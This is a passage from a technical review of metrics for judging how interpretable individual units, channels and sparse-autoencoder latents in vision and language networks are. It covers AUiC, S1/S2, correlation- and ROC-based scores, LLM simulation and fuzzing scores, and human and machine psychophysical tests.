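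In the supervised bottleneck, each of 70 channels learned to detect one concept, either a material (11 channels) or an object part (59 channels). The labels came from Broden+, a collection of datasets with labelled parts and materials. Losch and colleagues first trained only the bottleneck, then retrained the layers after it on Cityscapes.

The unsupervised bottleneck used no concept labels. At each position in the image, a softmax function turned the channels' values into positive numbers that sum to 1. During training, Losch and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.01, which pushed the largest number towards 1 and the others towards 0. After training, they made the output one-hot by setting the channel with the largest value to 1 and all others to 0. Some versions had several such groups of channels side by side, with one channel set to 1 in each group.

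They also tried a penalty on uncertainty instead of the falling temperature, but the network still spread information over several channels. In the best version with the penalty, segmentation accuracy (the mean IoU over the 19 classes) fell from 74.0% to 36.7% when they kept only the winning channel. The same layout trained with the falling temperature lost only 1.4 points.

To compute AUiC, they compared the channels with three sets of labels:

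- the 19 Cityscapes classes
- Cityscapes-Parts, a new set in which they labelled 40 concepts on 100 Cityscapes images, including vehicle wheels, building windows, and plain and cobbled road
- 729 Broden concepts, covering objects, parts, materials, textures and colours but not scenes.

The largest gains were for the unsupervised bottleneck on the Cityscapes classes. AUiC rose from about 0.05 to almost 0.6 at stage 4, in the middle of the network, and from about 0.1 to 0.6 near the end. The headline claim of an up to six-fold improvement fits the late layers, but the stage 4 figures imply almost twelve-fold. If no channel is below 0.5, the closed form gives a mean balanced IoU of 0.8 for an AUiC of 0.6, and about 0.53 for an AUiC of 0.05.

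On the broader Broden labels, the supervised bottleneck did best, with AUiC rising from below 0.05 to 0.2 in the late layers. It was also the only kind that helped at stage 3, the earliest position tested. The ranking of the two bottlenecks reverses when the labels change, so a layer's AUiC means little unless the label set is stated. The workshop paper had found gains of up to four-fold in a smaller test that used only PSPNet and 11 images with part labels.

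Part of the improvement in AUiC may come from removing unaligned channels, not from better detectors. The original layers have 1,024 channels at stage 4 and up to 4,096 near the end. Even if stage 4 contained a perfect detector for each of the 19 classes, its AUiC would be only 0.02 if the other channels matched nothing. The best channels also seem to have improved. In pictures of the 20 best channels in each layer, the original ones produced irregular patches, while the bottleneck channels followed the outlines of objects. However, Losch and colleagues gave no AUiC for the top 20 alone.

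The formula also doesn't specify whether the average includes silent channels. The unsupervised layers chosen for the comparison at stage 4 had 50 channels, but only 18 were ever active in PSPNet and 12 in MS-OCRNet. A silent channel contributes 0, so an average over all 50 couldn't exceed 0.36 for PSPNet or 0.24 for MS-OCRNet. The value near 0.6 must therefore be an average over the active channels only, which is reasonable for someone who intends to delete the silent ones.

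These layers also reduced segmentation accuracy somewhat. With the unsupervised layer at stage 4, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.4% for PSPNet and from 79.6% to 75.9% for MS-OCRNet. With the supervised layer at the same position, it fell less, to 77.4% and 77.8% respectively.

Another reservation is that the Cityscapes classes are also the network's output. The network had only 12 or 18 active channels, so it isn't surprising that training pushed them towards the 19 classes. Losch and colleagues observe that the unsupervised channels are "early aligned with the output classes". A channel that means "car" shows that the network has recognised a car by stage 4, but not which parts or textures it used. The supervised channels give that kind of information, despite their lower AUiC on the classes.

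Choosing thresholds on the same images used for scoring may inflate the scores of channels with many different values, because the search has more thresholds to try, but it has almost no effect on one-hot channels. If this happened, the true gap between the original layers and the unsupervised bottlenecks is wider than the measured one.

The stability scores, averaged over the three label sets, separate the unsupervised layers from all others:

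| Layer | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | After PSPNet's pyramid module (late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Plain bottleneck | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Supervised bottleneck | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Unsupervised bottleneck | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The values near 0.94 mostly follow from the design, since one-hot channels have only two output values. The low values for the supervised bottleneck are more informative. Training a channel on one concept improved its best-case match but didn't stop it from responding weakly to other things. Losch and colleagues also added a softmax to the supervised layer, which doubled stability to 0.20 but cut AUiC by two thirds, to 0.07. Because the two scores can move in opposite directions, neither can replace the other.

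### Many channels for one concept

AUiC doesn't penalise a layer in which many channels match the same concept. It matches each channel to its best concept independently, then averages the scores regardless of which concepts were matched. A layer of ten channels that all detect roads with a balanced IoU of 0.9 has an AUiC of 0.8, and so does a layer of ten channels that detect ten different concepts equally well. Network Dissection's count of distinct concepts would be 1 for the first layer and 10 for the second.

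Doumanoglou and colleagues combined the two ideas in a pair of metrics for comparing sets of directions in a layer. Let $\phi_i$ be the IoU of direction $i$ with its assigned concept $c_i$. They call the metrics $S^1$ and $S^2$, where the superscripts are labels, not powers. $S^1$ is the area under the number of directions that reach each pass mark, and $S^2$ is the area under the number of distinct concepts that reach it:

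$$S^1 = \int_0^1 |\{i : \phi_i \geq \xi\}|\, d\xi \qquad S^2 = \int_0^1 |\{c_i : \phi_i \geq \xi\}|\, d\xi$$

The argument used for AUiC gives closed forms here as well. $S^1$ is the sum of all the IoUs. $S^2$ is a sum over distinct concepts that includes only the best direction for each one:

$$S^1 = \sum_i \phi_i \qquad S^2 = \sum_{c}\, \max_{i:\, c_i = c} \phi_i$$

For example, if three directions match wheels with IoUs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and a fourth matches sky with 0.6, then $S^1$ is 1.8 and $S^2$ is 1.1. The two weaker wheel directions raise $S^1$ by 0.7 but add nothing to $S^2$.

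Unlike AUiC, both metrics use plain IoU, with thresholds from 0 to 1, and don't divide by the number of directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues wanted absolute comparisons between sets of different sizes, so neither metric has the fixed upper limit that the first criterion requires. Dividing $S^2$ by the number of channels wouldn't fully solve this. A layer with 4,096 channels and a list of 729 concepts could then score at most 0.18, even if it detected every concept perfectly. Dividing by the number of concepts would instead cap a 20-channel layer at 0.03. A metric that penalises shared concepts can reach 1 only if the layer and the concept list are the same size, or if its definition of a perfect score accounts for both sizes.

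They also assigned concepts on training images and computed the IoUs on validation images. But they used learned thresholds for the directions their method found and Network Dissection's top 0.5% for the original channels. Some of the new directions' advantage could therefore come from better thresholds, which both would have had under AUiC.

$S^1$ and $S^2$ can rank the same sets of directions differently, as Doumanoglou and colleagues found when they compared their method with a supervised one. The supervised method trained 660 directions, each with labels for a different concept (an object or part), so $S^1$ and $S^2$ are equal for this set. The 512 directions found without labels scored higher on $S^1$ but lower on $S^2$. In VGG16, even the original channels scored higher on $S^1$ than the supervised directions. Judged by $S^1$ alone, those channels would count as more interpretable than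 directions trained to match concepts, mainly because $S^1$ can count the same concept for many channels.

Channels can share a label without being redundant. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a network may represent one concept along several directions, each covering different examples. Two channels might respond to the fronts and backs of cars, and if the list contains only "car", both get that label. If each covers a different half of all car pixels and nothing else, each has an IoU of 0.5, so $S^2$ is 0.5, even though together they cover every car pixel. Distinguishing this case from true duplication requires checking whether the channels are active in the same places.

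*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, which carries AUiC's approach into 2025 through $S^1$ and $S^2$, includes such a check. It reports the average number of directions active on each image patch. The results for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, with 512 directions in each set, were:

| Directions | $S^1$ | $S^2$ | $S^2/S^1$ | Directions active per patch |
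|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 34.61 | 18.74 | 0.54 | 1.79 |
| Principal components | 19.41 | 5.62 | 0.29 | 10.05 |
| Learned without labels | 52.51 | 37.78 | 0.72 | 1.28 |

The variant in the third row scores highest. Compared with the original channels, its $S^1$ is about 1.5 times as high and its $S^2$ twice as high, so the learned directions match concepts better and share them less. Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, score lowest on both metrics. About ten of them are active on each patch, which suggests that many respond in the same places.

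Principal components also show that a sum can grow while covering few new concepts. Increasing their number from 384 to 512 raised $S^1$ from 16.57 to 19.41, but $S^2$ only from 5.60 to 5.62. Almost all of the 128 extra directions repeated concepts that an earlier direction already matched at least as well.

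## The view that a concept should predict when the channel is active

Network Dissection and AUiC both turn a channel's activations into a mask before comparing them with a concept, so a pixel just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead treat a description of a unit as a readable approximation of the function from the input to the unit's activation, so someone who learns that a channel responds to bicycle wheels should be able to predict which images give it high values. A score should measure how good those predictions are over the whole probing dataset.

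This view covers when a unit is active but leaves out how it affects later layers. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of a 2023 study discussed below, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The network could use it to signal that the next word needs a capital letter or to count sentences, and perfectly predicting its activity wouldn't show which. Oikarinen and colleagues consider explanations of a unit's effect equally important but leave them out of their framework.

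### Eighteen metrics as functions of two vectors

The NeuronEval framework represents the two lists of numbers that every evaluation compares as an activation vector $a$ and a concept vector $c$, whose entries can be 0, 1 or a probability in between. Every metric $M$ is a function $s_M(a,c)$.

For example, the common check in which people judge a unit's top images measures precision. Write $B(a)$ for the activation vector after a threshold has turned it into zeros and ones, and let $c_i$ be 1 if most raters see the concept in image $i$. The score is then

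$$s = \frac{\sum_i B(a)_i\, c_i}{\sum_i B(a)_i}$$

If the entries of $c$ are labels from a dataset and the denominator is the size of the union, the result is IoU. If a language model guesses the entries from a description and the metric is Pearson correlation, the result is a simulation score, explained below. Oikarinen and colleagues express 18 metrics this way, including some that none of the 19 studies had used.

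The common form lets researchers change one part of an evaluation, such as the metric or the source of the labels, and keep the rest the same.

Some evaluations don't test whether a concept predicts when a unit is active. One method compares a unit's description with a "correct" one written by people, without looking at the activations again. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust this method because many units have no single correct description. A unit may respond to several things, or to a visual pattern that is hard to put into words.

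### How the metrics differ

To see what scores well on each metric, suppose a concept appears in two of ten images. The channel's activations are 5 and 3 on those two, 4 on one image without the concept, and 0 on the other seven.

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. With means $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ over $n$ inputs, it is

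$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.74 in the example. If the labels are only 0 or 1, it simplifies to

$$r = \frac{(\bar a_1-\bar a_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_a}$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the mean activations with and without the concept and $p$ is the concept size. Here, that is 3.5 × 0.4 / 1.89. A high correlation therefore requires a large gap between the two means relative to the channel's overall spread. It also requires similar values on all images with the concept. A channel with activations of 5 and 1 on the two images with the concept and 0 elsewhere has an IoU of 1 but a correlation of only 0.80, because a yes-or-no label can't predict the difference between 5 and 1.

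**Cosine similarity** leaves out the subtraction of the means:

$$\cos(a,c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

The cosine between the channel's activations and the concept labels is 0.80 in the example. If both lists contain only zeros and ones, the cosine equals the square root of precision times recall, so it is closely related to F1. Adding a constant to every activation changes the cosine, which is a weakness because the next layer can cancel that constant exactly. Adding 10 to all ten activations lowers the cosine with the true concept from 0.80 to 0.55 and raises the cosine with a concept present in every image from 0.54 to 0.99. The correlation with the true concept stays at 0.74.

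**The area under the ROC curve** uses only the order of the values. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a curve that shows the trade-off between hits and false alarms as a threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it. If $n_1$ inputs have the concept and $n_0$ don't,

$$A = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i>a_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]\right)$$

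In the example, 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.94. This version treats the concept as the truth and the activations as the prediction. The reverse version splits the inputs into active and inactive and measures how often an active input has a higher concept value than an inactive one. It gives 0.83 in the example if every nonzero activation counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues call the reverse version "AUC" and the version in the formula "Inverse AUC".

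**The area under the precision-recall curve** also comes from a ranking, but it ignores correctly rejected inputs. Going down the list of images from the most active, one computes precision $P_m$ and recall $R_m$ after each step $m$ and adds up

$$\sum_m (R_m-R_{m-1})\,P_m$$

The top-ranked image has the concept, so recall reaches 0.5 at a precision of 1. The second image doesn't have it but the third does, so recall reaches 1 at a precision of 2/3. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.83. A reverse version of this metric ranks the inputs by their concept values and uses the channel's activity as the ground truth, which gives 0.77 in the example.

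The ROC and precision-recall areas can differ greatly for a rare concept. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images have the concept, and 500 others activate the channel more than any of the 50. The ROC area is 0.99 because the 50 rank above almost all the other images. The precision-recall area is 0.05 because 500 images without the concept rank above the first image with it.

**Mean activation difference** is $\bar a_1-\bar a_0$, or 3.5 in the example. It has no upper limit and doubles if the activations double.

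### INVERT and CoSy

The ROC area came into use in this field largely because it needs less labelling than IoU. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a method designed to work without segmentation masks and for any kind of neuron. INVERT reduces an activation map to its average, so labels for whole images are enough. It then searches for the concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest ROC area, treating the concept's labels as the ground truth.

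A score of 0.5 corresponds to chance, which makes the score easier to interpret than an IoU of 0.04. The ROC area is also equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, so each label comes with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the channel were unrelated to the concept. But this p-value is valid only if the concept was chosen in advance. On ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, INVERT chooses from 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, before combining any of them. With that many candidates, some would have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so a p-value below 0.05 for the chosen concept is weak evidence unless the test corrects for the number of candidates.

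The correct label for an output neuron is the class it was trained on. INVERT found this label for 73–87% of output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, while Network Dissection found it for 19–20%. On two segmentation networks, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. The gap on classifiers is probably weak evidence about IoU on ordinary channels, because a classifier's output neuron gives one value per image and has no map to compare with a mask.

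Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that INVERT tends to choose narrow concepts, so they add a minimum concept size. For one ResNet18 neuron, the best formula of three concepts was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of the images and had an area of 0.96. With a minimum size of 1%, the best formula described public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the area fell to 0.82. The researcher's choice of minimum size therefore affects both how general the label is and its score.

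*CoSy* extends the approach to descriptions that no dataset has labels for. It uses a text-to-image model to generate images from the description, then compares the neuron's average activation on them with its activation on ordinary control images. It uses two metrics: the ROC area, and the mean activation difference divided by the standard deviation on the control images. The area is robust to outliers, while the difference measures how strongly the description activates the neuron. In the ten-image example, the scaled difference is 3.5/1.41, or 2.5.

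In a check on 50 output neurons from each of four networks, the true class names had average areas of 0.98–0.99 and scaled differences of 6.5–13.1. Random class names had areas of 0.44–0.49 and differences close to 0. The neurons responded slightly more to generated images than to real ones of the same class, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

The two metrics sometimes rank methods differently. *CoSy* compared INVERT with CLIP-Dissect, which picks words using a model that matches images to text. On the four convolutional networks, INVERT had the higher or equal ROC area, but CLIP-Dissect always had the larger difference. INVERT selects its labels by ROC area, which may give it an advantage on that metric, and the gaps were small compared with the variation between neurons. A third method, MILAN, had ROC areas between 0.44 and 0.65. It often produces phrases such as "white areas",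 which are hard to turn into a picture, so its low scores may partly reflect the image generator. *LINE* (2026), which describes neurons in vision models, still uses both *CoSy* metrics as its benchmark.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall with generated images and precision with human ratings of the natural images that most activate the channel. Together these give an F1 score without anyone labeling the whole dataset.

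### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

For language models, the concept vector usually comes from another language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Given only a neuron's description and a text, a model then predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

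This is the closest match to the view that an explanation should predict activations, though correlation was partly a compromise. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a teaching page, Bills and colleagues also tried replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring the change in the network's output. That took a lot of computation, and they found correlation to be a reasonable substitute.

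A poor description can still get a high simulation score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined neurons in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own assessment. These neurons were active only 64% of the time when their descriptions predicted activity. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the choice of texts. To save money, researchers often take half the texts from those that activate the neuron most and pick the other half at random. If the neuron is rarely active, the sample contains few texts on which an overly broad description could make wrong predictions.

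Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, question whether a description needs to predict the strength of the activation at all. An SAE latent is zero almost everywhere, so knowing when it is active accounts for most of the variation in its values. They treat a description as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating texts, and they propose cheaper scores on that basis. The judging model's task differs between the methods:

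| Score | What the judging model receives | What it must answer | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a description and a text | how active the latent is on each token | $3,600–18,700 |
| Detection | a description and a text | whether the latent is active anywhere in the text | $588 |
| Fuzzing | a description and a text with some tokens marked | whether the marks are on the right tokens | $676 |

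The costs are for using Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, as the judge. The upper figure for simulation applies if the judge must predict one token at a time, as with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. EleutherAI, where Paulo works, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only the word "stop" would probably do well on fuzzing, because the judge can identify the right token in an activating text. It would do worse on detection if the test includes texts with "stop" in other contexts. A description that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow and misses the texts with "won't".

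Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A score that takes even less compute, the similarity between vector representations of the description and the text, reached only 0.32. These results support using fuzzing in place of simulation, but the top human rating was for descriptions that captured the activation of the tokens, which fuzzing also tests.

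Detection scores also depend on the mix of texts in the test. In their comparison of ways to write descriptions, Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. If a description led the judge to accept every activating text and 1% of the others, its precision in this test would be 99%. But they put activating texts at under 0.01% of the relevant total, and at that rate about 99 of every 100 accepted texts would be non-activating. Detection scores are therefore useful for comparing descriptions under the same test, but they don't show how reliable a description is on ordinary text.

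*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing scores as areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, and simulation scores as correlations from −1 to 1. According to its title, pipeline choices account for most of the variance in such scores. A low description score has at least three possible causes: the latent may have no simple meaning, the describing model may have described it badly, or the judge may have misapplied a good description. Paulo and colleagues found that, for the same latents, scores rose with a larger describing model and fell with a smaller judge. A description score is therefore closer to a lower limit on interpretability than to a direct measurement of it.

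### A test on units with known concepts

One way to choose between the metrics is to test them on units whose concept is already known, such as the output neuron for "beagle". Oikarinen and colleagues score every unit in a set $K$ against every concept in a set $C$. With 1,000 units and 1,000 concepts, there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They rank all the pairs by score and compute the area under the precision-recall curve, counting the correct pairs as positives. The result is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 if the scores are random. Because all the pairs share one ranking, a metric must also give scores that are comparable across units.

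The experiments cover 10 setups according to the text and appendix, and the averages match that count, although the caption of the results table gives 8. Six setups use networks trained on ImageNet or Places365. Two use 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, and the last two use the output neurons of GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. In three of the image setups, the labels are estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For metrics that need an activation threshold, Oikarinen and colleagues used 5% of the units to choose what share of inputs counts as active, and tested on the rest.

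The right-hand column below shows one of the ten setups, which adds 400 units for broader categories such as "dog" to the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Metric | Average of 10 setups | ImageNet with broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Precision-recall area, activity as truth | 0.841 | 0.884 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 | 0.876 |
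| Recall | 0.804 | 0.859 |
| ROC area, activity as truth | 0.765 | 0.714 |
| ROC area, concept as truth | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.187 |
| Precision-recall area, concept as truth | 0.690 | 0.113 |
| Precision | 0.672 | 0.083 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 0.661 | 0.437 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.013 |

The top four rows are also the metrics that passed the tests with missing and extra labels. Spearman correlation, which replaces values with their ranks, does badly because most of the ranks belong to inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. Pearson correlation drops from 0.877 to 0.661 when it is computed on top and random inputs. The formula is the same, so the drop comes entirely from the choice of inputs, which is a reason for caution about simulation scores.

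Much of the difference between the metrics appears only when the test includes the broader categories. Without them, and with true labels, 14 of the 17 tested scores (IoU and F1 count as one) were above 0.99. With them, precision scores much lower because it doesn't penalise labels that are too broad, such as "dog" for a "beagle" unit. Mean activation difference barely penalises labels that are too narrow. A "dog" unit is about as active on beagles as on dogs in general, so "beagle" scores almost as well as "dog". The version tested here isn't scaled by the spread of the activations, so its result doesn't carry over directly to *CoSy*.

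Correlation's average lead over IoU depends heavily on the two setups with bird attributes, which account for about 70% of it. Correlation scored 0.89 and 0.47 in those setups, and IoU scored 0.64 and 0.28. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU scored lower because thresholding discards information and no single threshold suits all units. AUiC addresses the second problem by searching for a separate threshold for each channel and concept, but their test didn't include that version, so it doesn't show whether correlation would still score higher. In the three setups with labels from SigLIP, the area under the precision-recall curve, with the channel's activity treated as the truth, came first and correlation came second. This matters for anyone who relies on a model for labels.

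Cosine similarity came second overall, but when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one of the bird setups, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the scores of all other metrics stayed the same. They recommend correlation instead.

They also caution against relying too heavily on this ranking, because final-layer units may differ systematically from hidden ones. Training pushes each output neuron to respond to one concept and nothing else. A hidden channel that responds to both wheels and faces has no single correct match on the list of concepts, so the test can't show which metric would correctly rank it between a channel that responds only to wheels and one that matches no concept.

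## The view that a score should need no list of concepts

Every score described so far requires someone to state a concept first, either as an entry on a list or as a text description. But a channel may respond to something that people recognise at once and that no dataset has a label for, like the white bars around widescreen pictures in *GAN Dissection*. Any score based on labels then counts the channel as uninterpretable. A longer list helps only partly, because it needs more labelling and, as with Mu and Andreas's formulas, the extra candidates also raise the scores of channels that match nothing in particular.

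Label-free scores measure whether the inputs that activate a unit have something in common, whatever it is. Some researchers test whether people can identify what the inputs share, and others use a model to compute how similar they are.

### The psychophysical task

In 2021, Borowski and colleagues applied psychophysics, the experimental study of how stimuli relate to what people perceive, to single units with a prediction task. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to compare nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly, nine that activate it weakly, and two new images, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant picks the new image they expect to activate the unit more, without having to name what the images have in common. The unit's score is the share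 of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Zimmermann and colleagues drew about 85 random units from each network and had about 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

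All nine networks scored about 80%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did worse. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to the score. But in the 2017 counts, ResNet had many more unique detectors than GoogLeNet. The two results are compatible because the count adds up distinct concepts over a whole layer, while the psychophysical score averages over units.

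Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with synthetic reference images, which an algorithm adjusts step by step until they activate the unit strongly. In every network, these images helped participants less than natural images did.

The study is more informative about networks than about single units. With 30 answers per unit, a score of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.14 at 95% confidence. Units in the same network still differed considerably, so Zimmermann and colleagues looked for simple properties that might predict the differences. Neither a compact peak in the activation map nor rare activation was meaningfully related to the human score. The result for rare activation is a little surprising, since the case for SAEs rests partly on the idea that rarely active units are easier to understand.

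The main drawback is cost. By their estimate, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000.

### Replacing the participants

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an index that needs no participants. It takes the $M = 5$ images that activate a unit $u$ most and compares every pair:

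$$\text{II}(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\text{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

They describe this as an average, but the formula divides by $M$ instead of the number of terms, $M^2$. This makes every value five times too large but doesn't change the ranking of units. The index has no fixed endpoints. Higher values are better, and the directions that Klindt and colleagues found by clustering activations had a mean of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. Neither mean shows whether a typical direction is interpretable.

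The similarity function can compare the two images' average colours, or it can be LPIPS, which compares the activations the images produce inside a trained image classifier. A third option gives a pair 1 if both images have the same class label and 0 otherwise, which reintroduces a list of concepts.

To validate LPIPS, Klindt and colleagues simulated a participant who picks the query most similar to any one of the nine strongly activating images. They compared the simulated choices with the human choices in Zimmermann and colleagues' data for a ResNet-50. The area under the ROC curve was at most 0.71, and agreement was good only in the first two of four groups of layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis of artificial networks to an early layer. This comparison tests how well LPIPS predicts a person's choice between two images, not whether units with a higher index also have higher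 human scores.

Klindt and colleagues considered using the simulated participant's accuracy as the score itself, but it was often at its maximum and so couldn't separate good units from very good ones. The next version solved this by scoring how clear each choice is, not only whether it is right. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the machine interpretability score (MIS). Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries. The calculation has three steps:

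1. For each query $q$, average its similarity $f$ to the images in each reference set, and take the difference:
$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e\in E^+} f(q,e) \;-\; \frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{e\in E^-} f(q,e)$$
2. Turn the gap between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:
$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$
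3. Average $p$ over 20 pairs of queries.

The similarity function is DreamSim, a model fine-tuned on human judgements of how alike two images are. Its output is a cosine similarity, so the bracket in the second step can't exceed 4. The paper gives $\alpha = 0.16$. Multiplying the bracket by 0.16 would cap the score at 0.65, but the reported scores reach 0.99, so the bracket is probably divided by $\alpha$ instead. Then, if $\Delta$ is 0.2 for the strongly activating query and −0.1 for the other, $p$ is $\sigma(0.3/0.16)$, or 0.87. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0.5 when the reference images don't favour either query.

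The machine score agrees with human scores much better than the earlier index did. Across the units in the 2023 dataset, the correlation between machine and human scores was 0.80. A perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit leave some noise in the human scores. When scores were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98 across 14 conditions. Those conditions include extra settings for two networks, probably the harder versions of the task described below. If so, they widen the range of scores and make a high correlation easier to reach.

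Zimmermann and colleagues then tested predictions on units that nobody had judged. They took the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. The predicted average human scores were 0.99 for the high-scoring units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low-scoring ones. The actual human scores were close to these predictions, and the correlation between machine and human scores across the new units was 0.85. This is the strongest evidence that any label-free score tracks human performance, although it covers only performance on the task that the score imitates.

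Because they did not have to pay participants, they were able to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The smaller human study had found no such relation with natural images.

### The MonoSemanticity score

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes the MonoSemanticity score, which is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, weighted toward those that activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues' index uses a fixed number of top images, but some units respond to a narrow set of images and others to a broad one, so no single number suits both. Pach and colleagues avoid having to choose a number by including every image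 in the dataset.

An image encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector, supplies the similarities. For images $n$ and $m$, $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which gives $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$. The weight of a pair is the product $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, so a pair counts only if both images activate the unit:

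$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. A unit that is inactive on most images would then score near 0 however similar its active images were, but the paper reports scores up to 1.00. The text describes a weighted average, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also treats the score as one. Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and both have a similarity of 0.1 to the third. The weighted average is 0.465/0.65, or 0.72, because the dissimilar third image has little weight. The score can range from −1 to 1.

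Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and to SAEs trained on CLIP's activations. The best neuron in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01, while the best latent in the widest SAEs scored 1.00. Latents averaged only 0.19 in one typical SAE and 0.13 in the widest ones. A score of 1.00 in a very wide SAE should be read with some caution, because if a latent is active on only two images, its score is just the similarity of that pair.

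A plain average over latents ignores how much each latent is used. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied SAEs for language models and found that the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, typically supply about 8% of the total activation on an input. In some SAEs, the latents with the largest share of the activation were also the least interpretable. They measured interpretability using text descriptions, but label-free scores that are averaged over latents have the same problem.

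### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Pach and colleagues compared the MonoSemanticity score with human judgments on 1,000 pairs of neurons from CLIP's last layer and from SAEs trained on CLIP and SigLIP. For each pair, three of the 71 annotators saw a grid of the 16 images that most activate each neuron and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the neuron with the higher score, for scores computed with two different encoders. It groups the pairs by the size of the score gap under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

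| Gap in score (DINOv2) | Pairs | Agreement with DINOv2 scores | Agreement with CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
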